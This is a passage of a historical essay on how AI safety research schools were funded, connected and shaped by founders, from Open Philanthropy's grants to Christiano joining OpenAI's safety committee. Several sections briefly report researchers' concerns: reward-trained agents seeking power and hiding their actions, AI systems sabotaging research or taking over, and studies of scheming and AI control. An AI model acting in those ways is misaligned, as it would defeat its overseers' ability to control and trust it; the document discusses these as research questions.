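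So Open Philanthropy could distinguish between the schools, criticise one of them in public and keep funding it. It is less clear whether the schools could have managed without its money. Russell had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He did not plan to announce a centre with only that funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to fund one soon.

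### The OpenAI grant and its disclosures

The $30 million for OpenAI was 60 times MIRI's first grant, or 20 times as much per year. Open Philanthropy wanted influence as well as research. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance. The money was for general support, and OpenAI then worked mostly on making AI more capable, so not all of it can be counted as funding for Christiano's or Amodei's research.

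Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best met its criteria, and said it based this judgement largely on its technical advisers' views, without saying which ones.

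In support of the grant, Open Philanthropy also argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be "an extraordinarily important organization", and that a partner inside the industry could give safety research more legitimacy and its researchers better careers. The first prediction has come true, which makes the grant look far-sighted, but it doesn't make the advice independent, because people who believed in OpenAI's importance were also likely to work there.

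Outsiders know of these ties because Open Philanthropy published them. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that from August 2017 the organization generally left relationships out of its public pages, and that it removed most earlier disclosures to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Its decision-makers still consider relationships before approving a grant, so a page that mentions no relationship may omit one they knew about.

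Christiano was also briefly a funder. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers about $120,000, enough to support one person for a year at $10,000 a month. He said no organisation employing him was involved. He expected to support topics outside the usual machine-learning paradigms or people with unusual backgrounds, though he warned in *AI alignment topics* that his list would favour problems he thought important. The sum was much smaller than the grants in the table. By the summer of 2017 he had received grants, advised a donor, reviewed a rival's work and become a donor.

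### From Puerto Rico to the Alignment Forum

The grants competition grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The conference brought AI builders from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers barred journalists and prohibited repeating a speaker's remarks without permission, so there is no public record of who persuaded whom. Open Philanthropy sent staff and later cited the conference as a reason to support FLI. MIRI's leaders decided soon afterwards that the field's funding was about to improve and began preparing to grow, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015).

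An open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI followed. Russell, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein signed it, as did the sceptic Oren Etzioni. Their signatures are weak evidence of agreement about anything specific, but they show that the founders of three schools were part of one public effort before most of their main papers existed. Amodei attended the Future of Life Institute's next conference, in 2017, and the institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) describes him as a co-author of "Concrete Problems".

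The main online meeting place was LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2009. From about 2015, MIRI also ran a smaller site for technical work, the Agent Foundations Forum, which the Alignment Forum later replaced. *AI Alignment Forum* dates the trial version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October. The team that maintained LessWrong built the new forum to be a single place where researchers could discuss every idea in the field and newcomers could learn about them.

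The forum opened with three series of posts, which alternated at one post a day for several weeks. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote about embedded agency, the problem of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Christiano compiled a series on iterated amplification, and Rohin Shah, then at Russell's centre, compiled one on how machines could learn people's values. A newcomer who read all three would have met three different accounts of the problem within two months. MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced the embedded agency series to its supporters as part of the launch.

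The forum launched without a series for "Concrete Problems", whose supporters mostly addressed other machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt, for example, held a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016, with support from the FLI programme. As Shah noted in *Alignment Newsletter 31*, only members could post on the forum, though every post also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could respond. The rivals therefore argued in public, but on a site descended from MIRI's and before an audience that Yudkowsky had first gathered.

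Researchers from different schools also spoke to the same students. In the spring of 2019, a Stanford course included talks by Irving on OpenAI's safety work, Shah on alignment in general and Garrabrant on embedded agency, all within about three weeks.

### People in more than one school

Christiano's early work with MIRI was in its tradition and included two papers that did not involve machine learning. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), he, Yudkowsky and two others addressed an old obstacle in logic, that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot define truth for its own statements. They showed that a system can come very close if it instead assigns probabilities to its statements, including statements about those probabilities. The other paper, on the prisoner's dilemma, described programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove the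 other will too.

Russell served as a research adviser to MIRI while he built up his own group. Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, moved to Russell's centre around 2017. At MIRI he had co-written the paper on logical induction that later won over Open Philanthropy's reviewer. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university research groups. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative $705,000 to continue its work with Russell's centre, including a year's support for machine-learning researchers.

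The 2015 grants created other links. Jessica Taylor of MIRI joined Owain Evans at Oxford on a $227,212 project to infer people's preferences from behaviour that isn't fully rational, a central subject of Russell's research. Steinhardt's grant paid for SPARC, a summer school that had received substantial early support from MIRI. Christiano taught courses there on AI and values and on interactive proofs, the branch of complexity theory that he and Irving later used to analyse debate.

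But the overlap involved only a handful of people, and many in each school never worked in another. Russell's centre began with seven other professors from Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan as investigators or collaborators, all with established careers in AI or psychology. The people who connected the schools were mostly founders and advisers, who could affect what a whole group read or which proposals won money, so their influence may have been out of proportion to their number.

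### A map of co-authors

In 2026, a group of doctoral students in the social sciences tried to measure the links across the whole field. For *What holds AI safety together?*, they collected 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. The students concluded that AI safety is less a unified field than a "trading zone", where universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power but stay independent.

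To find the people who connect the network, they also counted, as Roytburg and Miller did, how many of the shortest chains of co-authors pass through each person, a measure called betweenness. Authors who had listed different employers on different papers made up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved mid-career between universities, companies and non-profits.

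These figures can fit together if many authors tie at zero, leaving far fewer than a quarter above the cut-off. Otherwise, 60% of a quarter of the 1,815 authors would be about 270 people, while 10% of all the authors is only about 180. Many ties are likely, because someone with only one paper in the collection can't connect two groups of co-authors. But this also weakens the result, because an author needs at least two papers both to score above zero and to have listed different employers. Productive people would therefore look like bridges even if changing jobs made no difference. The test should have compared movers with non-movers who had written the same number of papers.

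The single large network is also less impressive than it sounds, because the papers average more than nine authors each and one shared author is enough to join two large groups. "Concrete Problems" alone connects people from Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford.

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind contributed the most papers, but leading universities were far more central in the co-authorship network, which suggests that the companies' researchers mostly wrote with colleagues at the same company. Across the whole network, institutions worked with others of their own type only slightly more often than expected by chance.

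Commenters objected mainly to the choice of papers. The students had picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking them against four reading lists, including LessWrong's best posts and the recommended reading from Russell's centre. One commenter pointed out that this limits the sample to what a few groups consider important, and that about 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems" alone. Another noted that MATS, one training programme for alignment researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the work of similar programmes would bring the collection to 400 or 500. Mentors in such programmes come from elsewhere, so a paper written in one of them may look like a university's work.

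The students replied that choosing papers by keyword could also distort the results because the field is so varied, and they planned to repeat the analysis with a larger collection. Until they do, the study is better evidence about the best-known papers than about the field as a whole. It also groups authors by employer, not by school of thought, and extends four years past the founding period. It therefore cannot show how often a follower of Russell wrote with one of Christiano's.

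In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that communities interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk merged into one, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing knowledge at the same time. They examined this in four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. On a forum, for instance, people can come across the idea that AI may be catastrophic, find out about jobs in safety research and later have their own research discussed.

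This account explains how a belief could spread without anyone testing it from outside. But it treats AI safety as one community, so it is better at explaining what its members have in common than why MIRI and Christiano disagreed for a decade. Much of their disagreement took place on the forums that Ahmed and colleagues see as holding the community together.

### Did shared money and venues make views converge?

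Shared donors and meeting places may have made the schools more alike. Researchers who need the same grant have a reason to describe the problem in the donor's terms, and people who read the same posts pick up the same vocabulary. By late 2018, the schools were at least drawing on each other's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published that November, weeks after the forum's launch, cited work by Russell, MIRI, Christiano and the "Concrete Problems" team, and aimed to combine the problems they had described into one coherent picture.

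Alternatively, sharing a funder and a forum may have let the rivals argue in public. Open Philanthropy published its criticisms of MIRI and most of the reviews behind them, and MIRI published its predictions about the reviews and its comments on them. If each school had had its own donor and journal, they could have ignored one another.

The second reading fits the record better for methods. Russell, Christiano and MIRI had proposed different research before FLI paid any of them, and they were still pursuing different research three years later. Shared institutions did not produce agreement about the danger either, as Bensinger's 2021 survey showed.

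The assumptions the schools shared are harder to explain. Christiano's 2015 proposal already describes a system serving "a human operator", and Russell's already refers to the potential loss to "the human". Both start with one person and one machine. The grants may have rewarded this habit, but they cannot have created it, because the proposals came first. Both men wrote their proposals after *Superintelligence* appeared and after the Puerto Rico conference, so the habit could have a common source.

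A third explanation is selection. Donors who worry about AI risk will tend to fund people who already worry about it, so grantees would have similar views even if neither the money nor the forums had changed anyone's mind. A survey taken after the grants cannot distinguish selection from convergence, because both would produce the same answers.

Surveys of the same people before and after they entered the field could help distinguish convergence from selection. If newcomers arrived with varied estimates of the risk and moved towards their colleagues' estimates over the next few years, that would favour convergence. If they arrived with similar estimates that later diverged, that would favour selection followed by open argument. Nobody appears to have collected such answers in the founding years, and people's memories of their earlier beliefs are a poor substitute.

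The 2015 competition could also help test whether funding leads researchers to adopt a donor's view. About eight of the 37 winning projects were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Researchers could compare those teams' later work with that of applicants who narrowly missed out. If funding has this effect, the eight teams should have adopted the field's terms and assumptions more often. However, a sample of eight could reveal only a large effect, and FLI has not published the rejected proposals.

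A third test would be to look at people these donors did not pay. Google owned DeepMind, so its safety researchers did not depend on Open Philanthropy, yet in 2018 they drew on the same texts as everyone else. This suggests that the schools' ideas could spread without the money, but it is weaker evidence about the forums, because DeepMind's researchers could read those too. A better comparison would be with researchers who worked on the safety of learning systems without following LessWrong or attending FLI's conferences, for example in robotics or aviation. If they also started with one machine and one operator, the assumption probably came from ordinary engineering. The alignment schools more likely got it from each other if these researchers usually started with crews, regulators and several machines at once.

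## Did the new schools create founder effects of their own?

Former members of the newer schools now run AI companies, research organisations and university groups, and several of the methods they proposed between 2016 and 2018 are still in use. This is a founder effect only if later researchers kept those methods without re-examining them.

A school can also influence researchers who take an idea from a founding paper, follow a founder whose interests have since changed, or take up whatever work an institution will fund. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems", but Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, later led Anthropic's interpretability team. Anyone who took up the subject because of him was following a founder rather than the paper.

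### From scalable oversight to automated alignment research

Christiano's school has the clearest line of descent. Jan Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, co-led by Leike, to build an AI system that could do alignment research. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and Leike went to Anthropic. According to *What just happened?*, Anthropic has since pushed hard to automate alignment research. Ngo expects that Leike had a lot to do with this, because Leike had argued for it for years.

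Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, sketched the plan in a comment on Ngo's essay. Under it, developers build AI systems in successive generations. Each generation must not take over, and it must help developers ensure that the next one meets the same two conditions. To help, it must be good at the work and not sabotage it.

This is the inductive argument for iterated amplification, except that the AI now does research, such as investigating an incident and reporting what happened. No computer can score such a report, so people still need a way to judge work they could not easily have done themselves.

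The argument also still has its old weakness, which is that the handover in every round has to succeed. If each handover has an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row succeed only about 60% of the time. At 99%, they succeed about 90% of the time.

Ngo objects that nobody can measure how close an AI is to taking over, so developers could believe the plan was working until it failed. He would prefer a stricter condition, that an AI gains no more power for itself than people gain by using it. He compares the developers to a British governor of India, who was hugely outnumbered and kept control only while the people he governed were divided. Copies of one model may be much less divided. He also thinks work on automating alignment research will speed up AI research in general, since the two need nearly the same skills.

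Researchers have re-examined the methods, most clearly in the debate experiments, some of which found no advantage. Marks also gives a reason for starting with RLHF that does not depend on Christiano's authority. Without a simple method to compare debate against, a researcher could not tell whether debate had helped or whether the benefit came from the human feedback that both methods use. However, Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and says neither went very far.

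A distinction Christiano drew in 2016 is a better candidate for a founder effect. He contrasted the alignment of prosaic AI with the view, common at MIRI, that researchers first had to understand intelligence much more deeply. Ngo argues that this left out a third possibility, in which companies build AI by scaling up known techniques and researchers use a deeper theory to align it. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion, because it can easily be read as alignment by prosaic methods, when Christiano meant the alignment of prosaic AI.

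If researchers neglected theory for this reason, they relied partly on an accident of wording when they should have relied on evidence. But many of them had other reasons to doubt MIRI's theory, including the poor reviews it received in 2016. Christiano himself didn't think his distinction ruled out theory, since ARC now looks for a mathematical account of how trained networks behave.

### Did other researchers defer to Christiano?

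Ngo's more serious charge in *What just happened?* is that people took Christiano's accurate forecasts, and his reputation for careful thought, as evidence that OpenAI's strategy was sound. Christiano had predicted that known techniques would go far and that AI would improve gradually, and Ngo considers him largely vindicated on both. But at OpenAI, Christiano worked on projects that his colleagues justified for quite different reasons from his own.

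The inference is bad, whoever made it. Being right that larger models will be more capable doesn't show that a particular company ought to build them. Ngo blames Christiano for not correcting it. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders confused Christiano's views with the company's. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Sebastian Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as a supporter of aggressively scaling up GPT-2. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported this.

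Ngo's best evidence of deference is his own behaviour. When he reread an old forum post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. He adds that he and most of his colleagues at OpenAI did no better than Christiano, whom he singles out because of his influence.

One researcher from OpenAI did not recognise his own reasoning in Ngo's account, and recalled telling everyone involved that a web-browsing model was not a good alignment project. Not all of the approval came from deference to Christiano, either. Yudkowsky, who rarely deferred to him, praised OpenAI's later paper on summarising because its researchers had predicted that too much training against a reward model would backfire, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing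 the work as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

Company rules can also explain public silence. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018, recalled that researchers had guidance to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and move on to health and climate. Changing this took months of internal pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembers an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers before publication. The staff mostly commented on how a paper would look, and researchers chose their projects with this in mind.

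Christiano has written that he tries to act as if each choice revealed to everyone what kind of person he is. Ngo thinks this rule works badly when applied to staying silent about an employer. People who don't know that an employee never criticises the company may take the silence as approval.

The subject came up again in September 2026, when readers asked Christiano about the agreement he had signed on leaving OpenAI. One described it as a promise not to disparage the company or interfere with its business relationships. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disputed the legal and practical analysis behind that description, and said he held no OpenAI shares. He signed the agreement in 2021, so it could not explain his silence before then.

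Another commenter on Ngo's essay argued that junior researchers defer because nobody leads AI safety, so they copy whatever its most respected members are doing. The commenter's example was AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned. Redwood Research, a non-profit run by Christiano's former co-author Buck Shlegeris, chose this work for reasons that, according to the commenter, many of its imitators never understood. Training programmes and small grant-makers expected these imitators to start experiments within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading.

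This describes a founder effect almost exactly, since people adopted the method without the reasons for it. But it is only one observer's impression, and much of the work it describes may never have appeared in a journal or at a conference.

### Christiano's return to OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (9 September 2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards. He remains a government adviser, and in that role will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

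The committee oversees safety at both the company and the Foundation. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. One reader of the announcement objected that much of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, which a ban on release would not prevent.

In his own statement explaining the decision, Christiano said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he believed the company could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the first year passes safely,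 these figures imply an average risk of about 6% in each of the following two.

He worried most about two dangers. The first was that once AI fully automated AI research, algorithms might improve more in six months than they had since the invention of the transformer. The second was that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this second danger was no longer just theoretical. He had raised versions of both concerns in his earlier work, so he doesn't seem to have changed his views to suit the position.

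Partly in response, a former OpenAI researcher resigned from the online discussion group of Constellation, a Berkeley research centre used by many AI safety organisations. The researcher argued that Christiano, by associating himself with OpenAI, was committing himself not to discuss AI companies honestly, and that Christiano's worldview had been the greatest single influence on Constellation's strategy.

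Another commenter doubted that Christiano was still so influential, because he had largely stopped posting when he joined the government. This commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to work inside powerful institutions while others stayed independent. A third commenter considered technical work for OpenAI unethical but the board position defensible, and trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if necessary.

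It is hard to tell from outside whether Christiano's ideas dominate Constellation. His silence on forums doesn't refute the claim, since people can keep using ideas they learned years ago. But accounts of the centre conflict. Ngo thinks nobody could persuade its members to pursue a strange and risky plan, such as campaigning hard for a pause in AI development, because they are used to judging work by its marginal benefits. One reply pointed to a prominent researcher there who had already published a strange and risky plan, and another said Constellation was a good place to get useful criticism of unusual ideas.

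### Why do alignment researchers study current models?

"Concrete Problems" urged researchers to work on existing kinds of AI system, and several of its authors went on to build such systems. Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and others, and Schulman led the team at OpenAI that built ChatGPT. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Most alignment research now consists of experiments on current models, as the paper recommended.

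Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, gave a new reason for studying current models. It argued that researchers should address alignment directly unless they had "a good excuse for not doing so". They used to have one, because no general-purpose and highly capable AI existed to study, but large language models had removed it. On this account, researchers study current models because the models are now worth studying, not out of unexamined habit.

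But members of the same school had helped to create those circumstances. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI was looking for systems "that present at least some of the opportunities and difficulties of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI as broadly capable as people). He then led the effort to build GPT-3. Ngo notes in *What just happened?* that Anthropic's researchers also built an assistant for their first paper so that they would have something to align, rather than setting out to improve an existing one.

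At DeepMind, by comparison, the only people who worked on language in 2018 and 2019 did so in game-like virtual worlds, as Ngo remembers it. A separate team, which hoped to build general AI, trained characters in simulations. For a while it was developing a large world called Gaia, where agents were supposed to become intelligent partly by hunting and eating each other. DeepMind's leaders thought an AI needed some kind of body to understand the world, and the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2.

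The existence of language models had not persuaded DeepMind that a model could learn about the world from text. It took Irving, arriving from OpenAI, to make the case. He argued that people experience the world directly and record what they learn in writing, so a model trained on text could learn it too.

This shows that people carried the approach from one company to another, at least at first, but it doesn't explain why the approach lasted. Once ChatGPT was famous, researchers who had never met Amodei or Irving could see for themselves that language models were worth studying.

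### What did Berkeley's researchers take with them?

Russell's centre has also sent people to influential positions, but few of them kept working on assistance games. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind's safety team and co-wrote its 2024 study of debate, a method from Christiano's school. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the first assistance-game paper in 2016, went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She also continued the Berkeley line of research, co-authoring the Minecraft study. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the 2016 paper's first author, became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, a non-profit known for finding ways to beat Go programs that play better than any person.

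These careers are too few to measure the centre's influence, and its graduates may have dropped the formal game but kept general ideas, such as the value of uncertainty about the goal. But if the centre had trained its members to accept its method uncritically, more of them would probably have worked only on that method.

Practical obstacles may explain part of this. Assistance games are hard to solve, and nobody has trained a leading language model with one. Universities also lack the means to try. Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science is "not structured to support" the cost of training the largest models, which includes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. The companies that graduates join already use RLHF.

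The Berkeley researchers also criticised their own founding work. Russell helped show in 2024 that hidden information can undermine the off-switch result, and Micah Carroll, then a doctoral student in the same group, co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Of the three newer schools, this one shows the least evidence of a founder effect in its methods.

### A test against 2,328 papers

If the founders still set the field's agenda, their problems should dominate what researchers publish. A 2026 count allows a rough test. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. These rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

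The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. These are the six largest, with two smaller ones for comparison.

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers | Place in the founding agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% | Not one of the five problems of 2016 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% | Close to the work on RLHF |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% | Related to distributional shift |
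| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 286 | 12% | Not one of the five problems |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% | Not one of the five problems |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% | One of the five problems, and the focus of Christiano's school |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% | MIRI's original programme |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | Developed later, at Redwood Research |

Researchers have evidently not spent ten years working through the list in "Concrete Problems". Only one of its five problems has a subfield under its own name. Side effects, reward hacking and safe exploration have none, and neither do assistance games, although papers on any of them could appear under other headings. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

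The count misses much of the work on control and agent foundations, which appears mostly in reports and on forums. A language model also classified work as safety or not from very little text. These faults make the small subfields look smaller than they are, but they could hardly explain interpretability's four-to-one lead over scalable oversight.

Interpretability may still owe its success to a founder. One branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the calculations a network has learned. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and led the work on the revised problem list of 2021, has called the surge of interest in this branch "misguided", according to Transformer. He attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, described the incentives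 in 2024, writing that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Other language researchers complain that newcomers to the subject ignore earlier academic work and reinvent its methods. This is what would happen if people learned a research programme from a small circle and did not check for work outside it.

But researchers have begun to question this inheritance too. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Marks, whose company did much to popularise interpretability, says that many researchers in the field consider it unhealthy and some of its progress illusory. Academics also have a practical reason to choose interpretability, since they can study a small open model without the budget to train a large one.

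The same dataset could help decide between these explanations. Its makers searched the text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found such links in about 600. If Hendrycks is right, interpretability should be more common among the linked papers than among the rest. The published totals do not break the links down by subfield, but the data are public.

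### How closed is the field?

The publication Transformer describes an AI safety community that has built its own system for training researchers, paying them and publishing their work. The community's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

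Many of the institutions have personal connections to Christiano's school. METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, began as a project of his Alignment Research Center. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These connections can help people work quickly, but they make it hard to tell whether researchers agree because of the evidence or because they know and trust each other.

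David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first answer is a possible sign of founder effects, because a group that hears only from its own members has fewer chances to discover a shared mistake.

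Some researchers have raised the same concern about studies of scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals. They compare these studies to attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behavior. A small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon wrote most of the papers on scheming. The critics want stricter experiments because they take the danger seriously.

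Defenders of the field's habits say ordinary publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the leading models have changed. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. The need for speed is a reason to publish before review, but it doesn't justify avoiding all outside criticism.

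The conference count qualifies this picture, because it shows the field growing mainly through people outside the original network. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the listed organisations or funders. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers available in full did, about 16%. The search missed an estimated 10% of links to organisations, but correcting for this would raise that share by only one or two percentage points.

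Both descriptions can be accurate, since the network may still shape what companies and safety non-profits do while most conference papers come from elsewhere. Outsiders can also take up a research question without being funded to do so, for instance after reading a well-known paper from Anthropic.

### Did the methods survive because they worked?

Results explain much of why some methods survived, and a founder's prestige was not enough to keep a method alive. According to *What just happened?*, alignment researchers in 2018 discussed iterated amplification far more than debate or recursive reward modelling. But later experiments concentrated on debate, Christiano's own organisation turned to explaining neural networks, and companies adopted RLHF because it made their models more useful.

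But usefulness to a company is a narrow test. It favours methods that improve today's products, whether or not they would keep a much more capable system under control. It also gives little reward to people who decide not to do something. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, recalls that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. They judged that the ideas would speed up AI development, so they published none of them and continued working on theory.

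The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit thinks it would have become larger and better known if it had pursued the other work. Marks, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges a related bias. The effects of what researchers did are easier to see than the effects of what they chose not to do, so hindsight tends to favour those who acted and gained influence by it.
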